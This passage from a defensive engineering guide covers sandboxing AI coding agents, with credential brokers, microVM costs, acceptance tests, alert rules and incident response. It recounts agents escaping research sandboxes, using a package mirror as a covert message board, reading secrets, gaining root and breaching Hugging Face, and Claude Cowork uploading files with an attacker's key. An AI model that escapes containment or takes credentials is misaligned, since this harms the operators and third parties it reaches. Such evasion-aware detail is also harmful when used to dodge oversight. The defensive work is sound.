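Deno ties each placeholder to named sites, and a program that prints the environment variable gets only the placeholder. With Cloudflare's version, the company can replace a credential at any time, and running sandboxes use the new one on their next request.

Part of the policy for step 7 might look like this in the format that Vercel uses:

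```json
{
  "allow": {
    "api.github.com": [
      {
        "match": {
          "path": { "exact": "/repos/shop/checkout/pulls" },
          "method": ["POST"]
        },
        "transform": [
          { "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer REAL_TOKEN" } }
        ]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The rule adds the token to requests that open a pull request in this repository. The final line, with code 403, rejects all other requests and is easy to forget. Vercel warns that conditions such as the path and method only determine which requests get the token. Without the final line, other requests would still reach GitHub, and an agent carrying an attacker's token could upload code to the attacker's repository, as Claude Cowork did when it uploaded files with an attacker's key.

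This policy can't check the branches because the request names them in its body, which these rules don't read. A push also names its branch in the body, so the company has to send both kinds of request through a broker that can parse them.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* described such a broker for Claude Code's cloud sessions. The session holds a limited credential, and a proxy attaches the real token only after checking the request, for example to confirm that it pushes only to the configured branch. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described the branch limit in July 2026. By November, Anthropic's documentation said that the proxy rejects branch deletions and tag pushes but doesn't limit which branches a push can update. It tells customers to set that limit with GitHub's branch protection.

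That is a sensible precaution with any broker, because the code host will enforce the rule even if the broker has a bug. The proxy still limits GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session. It also refuses GraphQL requests, which all go to the same path, so path rules can't distinguish one operation from another.

### Using a short-lived token instead

A simpler option than running a broker is to put a token with limited permissions in the runtime. GitHub, for example, can issue a token that expires after an hour and covers only one repository, with permission to push code and open pull requests. The launcher can request a token for each task and revoke it when the task ends. This is much safer than giving the agent a developer's personal token, which may cover every repository the developer can access.

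NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* describes a sandbox that allows only read access to GitHub by default. It shows how to allow pushes by putting a GitHub token in an environment variable and changing the sandbox's policy. Any program in the sandbox can read that variable, so the token's own limits matter a great deal.

The table compares what a misled agent or a malicious package can do with each method.

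| Attempt | With a broker | With a one-repository token |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the credential and use it elsewhere | Fails, because the runtime has only a placeholder | Works until the token expires or the launcher cancels it |
| Change another private repository | Fails | Fails |
| Push to another branch | Fails if the broker checks branches | Works unless the code host protects the branch |
| Put malicious code in the pull request | Works | Works |
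| Copy private data into the pull request | Works | Works |
| Start an automated build by pushing code | Works | Works |

A broker can't distinguish a legitimate fix from a malicious one, because both arrive as a permitted push from the right task. An agent can therefore trick the broker into misusing its authority, which Hardy called the confused deputy problem, although the broker's narrow permissions limit the damage. A colleague's review is the main defence against malicious code in the pull request.

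Reviewing a pull request can't keep private data in it from being exposed, because everyone with access to the repository, or anyone at all if it's public, can read the data as soon as the agent publishes it. The company should keep any file it wouldn't want in a pull request out of the runtime, and an agent that works on a public repository shouldn't have access to private ones in the same task.

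Builds often start before anyone has read an agent's patch, so the company's build system should run the agent's branch in an isolated runtime, with no deployment keys or other secrets, until a person approves the patch.

A broker and short-lived tokens work well together. If the broker itself uses a one-hour token for a single repository, someone who takes over the broker gets much less than full access to the company's code. A company that can't run a broker yet can reasonably start with short-lived tokens and branch protection, since it mainly gives up protection against token theft during the task.

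### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents do

Anthropic and OpenAI both run coding agents in their own clouds, with different defaults. A new environment for Anthropic's Claude Code can reach package registries and the other sites on a default list of allowed sites. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy, so the agent can reach GitHub even when network access is turned off. Connectors to outside tools also bypass the list, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

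In July, Anthropic's documentation said that cloud environments had no dedicated store for secrets, but Anthropic has since added a broker for other services. A customer can now save an API key as a "network secret", and a proxy adds the key to requests after they leave the virtual machine. Saving a key for a site generally also lets sessions reach that site, even if the network list doesn't include it. Every command that Claude runs can still read ordinary environment variables, including a GitHub token if the customer sets one there.

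OpenAI's Codex divides a cloud task into two phases. Setup scripts run with full internet access and install what the project needs. The agent then works offline by default, though customers can allow access to the whole internet or a list of sites. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes the secrets a customer configures available only during setup and removes them before the agent starts.

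This protects the secrets from a misled agent, but less well from a malicious package, whose installation code may have access to both the secrets and an open network during setup. Anthropic's network secrets don't have this problem, because the proxy never adds them to requests from setup scripts. A company that uses Codex should leave secrets out of setup unless the installation needs them, and limit the permissions of any it includes.

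OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that developers who run agents on their own machines use a credential broker, which they have to supply themselves. The environment still holds one OpenAI key that the agent's code can read, but the key only permits connecting environments. Leaving such a key in a runtime is reasonable because a thief could do little with it.

OpenAI's offline default is the better starting point when all of a task's packages are known in advance. But a bug fix sometimes needs a new package halfway through, and then somebody has to open the network. The coding agent's company can avoid this by running its own package mirror, which the agent can reach throughout the task but which holds no secrets and gives no access to other systems.

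### Network settings for the coding agent

| Route | Setting |
|---|---|
| Default | All traffic dropped, including name lookups |
| Packages | The company's mirror only, read-only, with a credential for this run |
| Code host | Through the broker only: one repository, one branch, one pull request |
| Model | Through a gateway that adds the API key, or no route if the agent's loop runs outside |
| Other websites | None |
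| Credentials in the runtime | A placeholder for the code host, and run credentials that only the mirror, the broker and the gateway accept |
| On the code host | Protected main branch, review before merging, no secrets in builds of unreviewed branches |

The mirror, broker and gateway should run in a separate namespace, on nodes without agents, and behind egress filters that they can't change. The broker, for example, should be able to reach the code host but not the metadata service or the Kubernetes API. If a developer asks for access to another website, the company can often copy the needed files into the repository or the mirror instead of opening a new route.

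## What isolation costs in speed, money and convenience

The coding agent now has its own microVM, a package mirror and a broker for the code host. These take time to start and memory to run, and they can get in the way of developers' ordinary work.

### How long a start takes

Firecracker can start a program with a minimal kernel in 125 milliseconds, but a developer waits longer because the node also has to prepare the container image and load the project's packages. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports complete container start times of 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata and 2.4 for Firecracker. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a competing runtime, and the paper's summary gives a lower figure for Docker, so the ranking is more useful than the exact times.

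A missing image delays startup much more than the choice of runtime does. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image first had to be downloaded over a 1 Gbit/s link. The container took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with three large Python packages.

Restoring a snapshot with one of those packages already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Restore time is roughly 0.32 seconds plus 3 milliseconds per megabyte. If that trend continues, a 1 GB snapshot would take about 3.4 seconds, so a single snapshot with every package would be slow to restore. Readie instead keeps a few dozen small snapshots and picks the best match for each script.

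Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with 1,535 data-science scripts in gVisor sandboxes, each with 8 cores and 8 GB of memory, on a 96-core server. Preparing all the sandboxes took 20 minutes in total, compared with about two hours with one large image and more than seven hours when each sandbox installed its own packages. The scripts were all in Python, so projects in other languages may gain less.

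Snapshots add more delay when an agent takes them while it works. *DeltaBox* measured two self-hosted sandbox systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, which took 1.07 and 0.84 seconds respectively to save a machine's state. An agent that saved its state before each of 100 steps would spend about a minute and a half waiting.

The other way to start a sandbox faster is to load less of its image. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the sandboxes in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. In a sample of images, the sandboxes read only 4% to 13% of the data, so DeepSeek fetches image data as programs read it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten nodes, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with more than an hour when the nodes downloaded complete images first.

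### Sizing a pool for 20 tasks a second

The number of machines starting at any moment is the number of new tasks per second multiplied by the start time. At 20 new tasks per second, a 0.125-second start means 2.5 machines are starting at any moment, and a 4-second start with image loading means 80.

A warm pool hides this delay from developers. With 4-second starts, about 80 replacements for claimed machines are starting at any moment, so a pool with 160 places has about 80 machines ready. The table likewise sizes each pool at twice the number of machines starting, and assumes that each place takes half a gigabyte of memory.

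| Start time | Machines starting | Places in the pool | Memory for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 seconds | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 GB |
| 4 seconds | 80 | 160 | 80 GB |
| 17.4 seconds, with an uncached image | 348 | 696 | 348 GB |

The tasks themselves need far more memory than the 80 GB pool. If each one lasts ten minutes, 12,000 are running at any moment, and at 2 GB each they need 24 TB. The pool adds about 0.3% to that, so memory use is a poor reason to do without one.

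Few companies start 20 tasks a second, which comes to 1.7 million a day. A company whose developers start 10,000 tasks in an eight-hour day averages one every three seconds. If each machine takes 4 seconds to start, one or two will usually be starting at once, and a few spare machines would cover most of the company's needs.

Bursts are harder to plan for. One DeepSeek installation of about 160 nodes creates more than 5,000 sandboxes a second at its peak, a rate that would empty a pool of 80 ready machines almost immediately. Tasks that nobody is waiting for can go in a queue instead.

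### Memory and slower work

DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one node. Its nodes have about 1.5 TB of memory on average, or roughly half a gigabyte per container and 2 GB per microVM. The two kinds of sandbox do different work, and Huang and colleagues don't present either number as a limit, so this is only a rough guide to how much extra memory a separate kernel needs.

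Firecracker itself adds only a few megabytes of memory. Most of the waste comes from the guest, which keeps its own copy of files the host has already cached and does not release memory it no longer needs. On bare-metal servers with 192 cores and 1.5 TB of memory, DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40% by letting microVMs share the host's cached files, but this raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%. Reclaiming idle memory left peak memory use about the same but cut total memory use over the run by 21%.

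Processor time is easier to share because agents spend much of a task waiting for the model. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes averaged no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. A moderate slowdown in running code may therefore add little to total task time.

How much isolation slows a running program depends on what the program does. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that gVisor was slower than an ordinary container at allocating memory, because it translates memory addresses twice. Both got slower as other busy workloads were added to the machine. Firecracker was slow just after starting but then kept a steady speed, so a microVM may be faster on a crowded machine.

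*Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) tested network-heavy work by comparing container runtimes serving web pages on ARM hardware. Kata handled the fewest requests at almost every file size. The study was about confidential computing, which protects a program's data from the machine's owner, and its results may not carry over to ordinary cloud nodes.

gVisor is most likely to slow a coding agent noticeably during file-heavy work. Installing packages can create thousands of small files, and gVisor has to handle every call that opens or writes one. Benchmarks of memory or web serving don't predict this slowdown well, so the company should time its own installation and test suite in each runtime before choosing.

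DeepSeek stopped unpacking an archive of the project and its tools in every sandbox and instead attached them as a ready-made, read-only disk layer. An evaluation that had taken 79 minutes then took 45.

### Graphics processors and bare metal

A microVM with few devices is poorly suited to work on a graphics processor (GPU). DeepSeek runs such code in containers inside ordinary QEMU virtual machines rather than in its Firecracker microVMs. It divides each GPU into isolated parts so that several tasks can run at once, and compiles the code elsewhere so that the GPU doesn't sit idle. To save start-up time, it reuses these containers after a "best-effort" clean-up, which gives up the protection of a fresh runtime. If only a few of a project's tests need a GPU, the company can run them in its build system after a colleague has reviewed the patch.

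Where nested virtualisation isn't available, microVMs also need a bare-metal server. Moore and Zenla put the cheapest bare-metal server on AWS at more than $4 an hour in January 2025, and the smallest virtual machine at less than a cent an hour. Their own product doesn't need bare metal, and the comparison favours it because one bare-metal server can replace many small machines. At $4 an hour, a server costs about $35,000 a year. If it runs 100 agents at once, each agent costs 4 cents an hour. A company with only a few tasks pays the same for a server that is mostly idle, and may do better with gVisor on ordinary nodes.

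### SideKernel and the complaints of developers

Speed was a minor complaint in Prasakis's informal survey, in which 26 people kept their coding agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried. Of the 33 who had used a sandbox, 8 disliked having to set up their tools and log-ins again, 8 had trouble with ports and networking, and 7 found file sharing hard or slow. Only 4 said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine.

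Of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. A third of all respondents worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects sandboxes to be rarer among developers in general.

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs, to address the three most common complaints. A developer types one command in a project folder, and SideKernel starts a new microVM using Apple's virtualisation software, a small Linux kernel from the Kata project and an Ubuntu file system. The project folder appears inside the microVM, and the agent's changes to it also change the original. The agent can ask for other files, but the developer has to approve each one on the Mac.

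If the agent starts a web server, SideKernel automatically makes it available to the Mac's browser. A proxy on the Mac adds the developer's Claude credentials to requests, so the credentials stay out of the microVM except briefly when someone first logs in from inside it. The developer can block all internet traffic except to Anthropic's API, and restoring it requires approval.

These conveniences weaken the isolation. Prasakis accepts that the agent can destroy anything in the shared folder and that a malicious agent could offer a harmful service through an automatically opened port. A "save" command also carries installed packages, including any malicious ones, over to later microVMs.

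Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for the Mac, using 23 yes-or-no tests based on the survey. Nine concerned file sharing, five networking and nine setting up the environment. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the job, however awkward. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. Only SideKernel could paste an image into a Claude session. Docker passed all five networking tests, but SideKernel passed three because it had no list of approved sites and no log of the sites an agent looked up.

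The scores count features, so they don't measure speed or resistance to attack. Prasakis also designed the survey, the tests and one of the products. SideKernel has had no formal security review, and Prasakis tried it on only two kinds of Apple chip.

### Fewer approval prompts

Isolation can also save developers time. Without it, a coding agent typically asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent run commands within set limits without asking. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% among its own staff.

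The lost prompts were weaker protection than they seemed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic tested this by replacing one prompt in each session of a coding study with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People might be more careful with their own files than in a test environment, but the decline over a session suggests fatigue.

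According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so the agent acts without asking the user for approval. If it runs directly on a developer's laptop, there is also no isolation boundary to limit what it can do.

Anthropic's own replacement, auto mode, uses a second model to judge each risky action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study, though Anthropic has an interest in that comparison. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, auto mode missed 17%. That is much better than a tired developer would do, but an agent that acts thousands of times a day still needs a boundary that holds when the second model is wrong.

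Users do push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about the design of the fix rather than safety, but they suggest that people read a question when it is rare and important. The coding agent should therefore run commands in its microVM without asking, and a colleague should review the pull request and any request for a new network route out of the microVM.

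### What breaks, and how to fix it

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because every new capability needs configuring. It ran into this with Claude Cowork, which at first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Some of the agent's tools also needed local programs, such as databases, that they couldn't reach from inside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved the agent's loop and those tools outside and left code execution inside. Customers' security software still couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators export its event logs, which is slower than live monitoring.

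For the coding agent, most problems have a quick fix that gives away far too much and a narrower one that takes more preparation.

| What breaks | The tempting fix | The least permissive fix |
|---|---|---|
| Private packages | Put the registry's password in the runtime | Let the package mirror hold the password and serve only approved packages |
| Local databases | Connect the runtime to the developer's machine or the host's network | Start an empty database inside the runtime and fill it with test data |
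| Debuggers | Turn on privileged mode | Run the debugger inside the runtime and forward one port to the developer for that session |
| Container builds | Mount the node's engine socket | Run a builder or a private engine inside the microVM |
| Browser log-ins | Copy the developer's cookies into the runtime | Use a test account, or have the developer log in outside and give the resulting token to the broker |

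The narrower fixes also have drawbacks. Docker gives each of its sandboxes a private container engine, but says the sandboxes don't share image layers. Two agents that need the same database image each download it, and deleting a sandbox deletes its copy.

A team can spare its developers much of the set-up by defining it once in a shared file. Cloud Native Now's *The Questions Every Team Asks About Docker Sandboxes* describes "kits", single files that list a sandbox's tools, credentials and approved sites. If the team reviews changes to that file as it reviews code, a developer whose test fails for lack of access can request it by proposing a change, and has less reason to work around the sandbox's restrictions.

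### OpenAI's restrictions after July

OpenAI had to introduce strict isolation while research was already under way. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its frontier models in research clusters after the Hugging Face incident, wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

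OpenAI applied its strictest requirements to all cyber-related work and to Astra, an upcoming model whose hacking abilities it thought might be critical. On 18 August, a significant number of those workloads had not yet moved to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

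OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Isolation caused only part of the delay, since the company was also expanding its monitoring and collecting evidence that its models were aligned. It estimated that the monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Much of this burden came from adding boundaries late. Hundreds of research jobs can depend on a shared service or a broad credential, and somebody then has to find an alternative for each job. A company just starting to use agents can avoid most of that work.

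### Whether people will leave the controls on

Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) argues that developers skip a sandbox if it is slow, and that every extra step gives them a reason to run the agent directly on their machine. Docker sells sandboxes and calls them fast without giving figures, but the bypassed prompts in Claude Code are good evidence that developers skip inconvenient controls. A strict control that developers turn off can leave a company worse off than a moderate one they keep, especially if the company believes the strict one is still working.

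Prasakis's survey supports only part of this argument. Most of the people who didn't use a sandbox had never considered one, so inconvenience can't be the reason. A company can get them to use one by making the isolated runtime the default.

Companies can also reserve the most inconvenient controls for the riskiest work, which keeps ordinary tasks fast and gives fewer people a reason to work around the rules. OpenAI does this with Astra and cyber research. DeepSeek uses containers for most software tasks and microVMs for security work, and keeps even the containers inside a larger virtual machine.

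Risk tiers fail when somebody puts a task in the wrong one. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every run that used tools. Its agents' earliest escape attempts came during a routine spreadsheet task. At DeepSeek, an agent ran an ordinary text search across its whole file system and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. A task's description is therefore a poor basis for choosing either a tier or a runtime, and even the lowest tier needs a boundary that can hold despite a mistake.

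The launcher should set the coding agent's isolation tier, so that a developer in a hurry can't pick a weaker one. If a team needs something that neither the standard Kata pod nor the separate namespace for container engines allows, the company can grant an exception for one repository, with a named owner and an expiry date. It can then fix the underlying problem before the exception expires.

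## Testing the isolation and responding when it fails

The coding agent's isolation now depends on settings in its manifest, the cluster, the cloud account, the package mirror and the code host. A mistake in any of them can go unnoticed for months, because the agent keeps working. The easiest way to find such mistakes is to start a runtime and, from inside it, try the actions the isolation should block.

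### An acceptance test for the coding agent

The test should start as an ordinary task. The launcher creates the runtime from the usual image and template, but runs a script in place of the agent. If an administrator creates a test pod by hand, it may end up in another namespace or on another kind of node, where different rules apply.

This part of the script checks which addresses answer:

```sh
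check() {
  curl -gsk --noproxy '*' -m 3 -o /dev/null \
    -w "$1 connected=%{time_connect} status=%{http_code}\n" "$1"
}
check http://169.254.169.254/latest/meta-data/
check "http://[fd00:ec2::254]/latest/meta-data/"
check http://169.254.170.23/
check "https://$API_SERVER/version"
check "https://$NODE:10250/"
check https://1.1.1.1/
check "https://$MIRROR/"
```

The launcher fills in the addresses of the API server, the node and the mirror. A connection time of zero means the script never connected, which is the right result for every address except the mirror's. If the script can't connect to the mirror either, the runtime may have no working network, and the other results don't show that the isolation works.

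An error message from a forbidden address also counts as a failure. If the metadata service returns a 401 (unauthorised), the request reached it, and only the token requirement and perhaps the hop limit still protect the node's credentials. A 401 or 403 from the Kubernetes API likewise means the network policy isn't working, even though the API refused the request.

| Check | Expected result | What a different result means |
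|---|---|---|
| Metadata service, on IPv4 and IPv6 | No connection | The node's rule misses an address, or the pod uses the host's network |
| Container and pod credential addresses | No connection | The rule covers only the machine's own metadata address |
| Kubernetes API and the node agent's port | No connection | The network policy has no effect, or it exempts the pod's own node |
| An outside website by address, and a name lookup | No connection, no answer | Data can leave the runtime directly |
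| An approved package from the mirror | The download works | The network is down, so the checks above prove nothing |
| An upload to the mirror | Refusal | Runs can leave files for one another |
| A forbidden address, requested through the mirror, broker or gateway | Refusal | A shared service offers a way around the filter |
| A push to another branch | Refusal | Neither the broker nor the code host limits branches |
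| Kernel version | The microVM's own | If it matches the node's, the agent is probably in an ordinary container |
| Tokens and keys in files and environment variables | A placeholder and this run's own credentials | The image, the snapshot or the launcher has added a secret |
| Service-account token | None | The template or the admission policy is wrong |
| Files and programs from the previous run | None | The launcher reused a disk or a machine |
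| The previous run's credentials | Refusal | Nobody cancels them when a task ends |

The checks on the shared services matter as much as the direct checks. OpenAI's runs in June would have passed the check on outside websites but failed the checks on uploads and on requests through the mirror.

Testing the last two rows takes two runs. The first leaves a marker file on every disk it can write to, starts a background program and sends its credentials to the tester. The second should use the same node, because a leftover disk on one node won't show up on another.

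The script can't show what the control plane would permit if a token got into the pod by mistake. An administrator can find out from outside by listing the permissions of the pod's service account:

```sh
kubectl auth can-i --list -n coding-agents \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:coding-agents:default
```

The answer should list only the basic permissions that Kubernetes gives every account, such as the right to check its own permissions. If pods, Secrets or tokens appear in the list, somebody has added a permission the agent doesn't need.

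The company should run the whole test again in the namespace for projects that need Docker, where the agent can be root in its microVM. The network results should be the same, since no network rule should depend on anything inside the guest.

### Assuming the node is lost

A runtime can pass every check and still have an unknown kernel flaw. So for the second test, the company assumes that code has escaped and gained root access on the node, and lists everything the code could reach from there.

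The list starts with the node: the disks and memory of its pods, their tokens and Secrets, the node's certificate, and the machine role. The machine role is included because the rule that blocks pods from the metadata service doesn't restrict root on the node. The company then looks up what each credential gives access to, adds that to the list, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add. At Hugging Face, a list that stopped at the first node would have missed the other clusters.

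Suppose that before hardening, the company ran its agents in its main cluster, on nodes shared with other programs. One such node has 20 pods: five agent tasks, 12 company programs and three system pods. Every pod has a service-account token. Each company program uses a Secret with two keys, and each agent holds a code-host token and a key for the model. After hardening, a node runs only five agent tasks and three system pods. The numbers are invented, but the method works on a real node.

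| What root on the node could reach | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other pods on the node | 19 | 7 |
| Service-account tokens | 20 | 3 |
| Keys from Secrets | 24 | 0 |
| Code-host tokens and model keys | 10 | 0 |
| The node's certificate and machine role | 2 | 2 |
| The log collector's own cloud role | 0 | 1 |
| Run credentials for the mirror, broker and gateway | 0 | 15 |
| **All credentials** | **56** | **21** |
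| Pods elsewhere that the credentials control | All 300 in the cluster | 0 |
| Network services | 40 internal ones and the internet | 9 |

The drop from 56 credentials to 21 understates the improvement. Fifteen of the remaining 21 work only with the mirror, the broker or the gateway, and the launcher cancels them when the task ends, which leaves six to examine closely.

The "before" column includes the whole cluster because one token, the storage driver's, can be used to create pods anywhere in it. An administrator can query Kubernetes to see whether each system pod's account may create pods, read Secrets or request tokens in any namespace. This check would have alerted Hugging Face to the storage driver's access. Keys also need to be counted individually, because a single Secret can hold more than a hundred.

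The nine services are the Kubernetes API, the cloud provider's API, the metadata service, a name resolver, the image registry, the log store, the mirror, the broker and the gateway. Root can rewrite the node's own firewall, so access is limited to these nine only if a filter outside the node enforces the limit. The company can check this by logging in to a spare agent node as root, clearing its local firewall rules and trying to reach a service that isn't on the list.

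### Why one pass is not enough

A test result describes the system only on the day of the test. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear by accident, through human error or several unrelated changes over days or weeks. Some changes also come from suppliers. For example, Anthropic's description of its GitHub proxy no longer includes the branch limit.

The launcher should run the acceptance test after every change to the image, the template, the network rules, the cluster version or a shared service, and block the change if a check fails. It should also run the test every night, to catch changes that nobody at the company made. A new node can stay out of the pool until one test runtime has passed on it. The lost-node list takes longer, so the company might redo it monthly and whenever somebody adds a system pod.

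Repeating the same checks won't find a new kind of flaw. After OpenAI rebuilt its mirror on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. An agent got out 35 hours later through a different flaw. OpenAI now recommends having agents continually try to break a company's most important security rules, and it was still building up its own testing of this kind when it published its account. Once a quarter, a smaller company could give a capable model a test runtime on a host that holds nothing of value and ask it to reach a harmless outside target.

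The time it takes to patch every kernel needs to be measured separately, because an old kernel passes every check above. Suppose a fix comes out on Monday, the company has a new node image by Wednesday, and most nodes run it by Thursday, but one node with a long session keeps the old kernel until the following Tuesday. The patching time to record is eight days rather than three, since an attacker needs only one old node. The microVM's kernel is separate from the node's and needs its own record. A snapshot also preserves the kernel it was made with, so restoring an old snapshot brings the flaw back, even on a patched node.

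### Signals worth an alert

Most of the useful evidence on a Kubernetes cluster is in the audit log, which records who did what to which object. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes, this log is off by default and costs extra, according to trackr.live. Without it, a company has no control-plane record of token requests, permission listing or new privileged pods.

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has published ready-made rules for nearly all the signals below. It matched them to public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion and doesn't claim they cover everything the agents tried.

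**Requests to the metadata service.** The coding agent has no reason to contact the metadata service, so the node should log each attempt it drops. Most false alarms come from cloud libraries that query the service automatically, so a request is more suspicious once the runtime's settings turn those lookups off. Google Cloud now has a finding for an AI agent that tries to fetch a service-account token from the metadata server. Google rates the finding as low severity by default and tells operators to look for other findings from about the same time, since the cause may be poor practice rather than an attack. The resource listed in the finding is a ReasoningEngine, an agent hosted by Google, so a company that builds its own runtimes still needs its own detection rule.

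**Unusual token requests.** Node agents constantly request replacement tokens, so trackr.live expects that a security team alerted to every request would mute the alert within a day. It suggests alerting only when a node requests a token for an account that has no pod on that node. This requires an up-to-date list of pods and nodes, which can stop updating unnoticed. The alert might also have missed the request at Hugging Face, since the storage driver probably had a pod on that node. Checking the token's lifetime against a limit is also useful, because the agent's tokens lasted 24 hours, while node agents normally request about an hour.

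An intruder with a new token often queries Kubernetes for the token's permissions. Deployment tools, management consoles and security scanners legitimately make the same request. trackr.live recommends logging which accounts make it over a couple of weeks, excluding those that need to, and alerting on the rest. On any cluster, it is suspicious for a node's identity to request its permissions in the system namespace. The administrator's permission check from the acceptance test should also trigger the alert. If it doesn't, the alert is broken.

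Networking and storage software often needs privileged pods, and a routine upgrade can recreate dozens of them in a few minutes. The alert for new privileged pods should therefore exclude specific images in specific namespaces rather than whole namespaces. The admission rules refuse privileged pods in the coding agent's own namespace, so the alert should cover refused requests there.

According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, rules that detect a machine's credentials being used from elsewhere are easy to set up and produce little noise. They raise false alarms at companies that send their cloud traffic through an office network or a second cloud account. A more serious weakness of GuardDuty, Amazon's detection service, is that it comes to treat the new location as normal and stops reporting it if the activity continues, according to trackr.live.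 The first finding should therefore open an investigation that stays open even when the findings stop. These rules also can't detect an intruder who uses the credentials from the node itself.

Blocked attempts also deserve attention. Monitoring systems often log them as informational because the defence worked. According to Kaspersky, Hugging Face blocked forged requests for several days and nobody reacted, while the agent kept trying until something else worked. A single blocked request from a coding agent usually comes from a package trying to send usage statistics to its maker, but hundreds of failures in ten minutes across several systems rarely have a harmless cause. An alert based on the rate of failures avoids most of the noise.

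### The missed alerts of 2026

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning ports in the research environment. The responders correctly traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package mirror as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop.

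On 5 July, the responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the mirror. They repaired it, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Cyber tests resumed two days later.

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July finally led to a shutdown, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, became root on a node and created a privileged pod.

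Hugging Face had a similar problem. Its monitoring linked the suspicious events but didn't raise the alert's priority or page anyone, according to trackr.live and Kaspersky. noze says instead that the events weren't correlated. Hugging Face's disclosure fits the first account better, since the company credits the correlation of signals with revealing the compromise. It has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

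The day of the week probably mattered, since the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, as did the agents' move into Hugging Face's clusters. Kaspersky recommends practising the response at night and on weekends. The coding agent's company can do this with little effort by running one forbidden check from a test runtime early on a Sunday and timing how long someone takes to stop the launcher.

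The responders who made the decision of 27 June already knew what was happening, so they needed a rule about when to stop rather than better detection. OpenAI now has such a rule for alerts from its monitors of the models' reasoning. The teams it pages are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. If responders had followed the 30-minute rule for the alert of 19 July, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But that alert came from a security tool, so the rule has to cover those tools as well.

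A company with a coding agent can adopt a stricter rule than a laboratory can, because pausing coding tasks for half an hour mostly annoys developers, while pausing a large research run may waste a lot of expensive computing. Whoever is on call should be able to stop the launcher without asking permission.

### The order of response

Deleting the runtime when an alert looks real stops the code inside it, but also destroys the disk and memory that show what the code did. Any stolen cloud key or code-host token still works after the deletion. The following steps, taken in order, preserve the evidence and deal with the stolen access.

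1. **Stop new runs.** The launcher refuses new tasks and pauses the ones on the affected nodes. It also has to suspend its clean-up timers, which would otherwise delete the evidence on schedule. The company should then search for runs it has missed. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research models involved, but found another version still running on 29 July.
2. **Cut egress.** A filter outside the nodes drops everything except the responders' own connections. The mirror, broker and gateway need the same treatment, since they can also carry traffic out.
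3. **Preserve disks, memory and logs.** Responders copy the disks of the runtime and the node, save the paused microVM's memory, and export the logs to an account that neither the agents nor the cluster can reach. The copies may contain working credentials, so few people should have access.
4. **Revoke credentials and signing keys.** The lost-node list shows which ones. If a stolen credential opens production systems, a second person should revoke it at once, while the first is still copying disks.
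5. **Rebuild the nodes.** The company makes new nodes from a clean image and doesn't reattach the old disks. It fixes the way in and passes both tests before restarting the launcher.

Preserved files can help identify the source of an attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems. This helped OpenAI establish that its agents were behind the attack.

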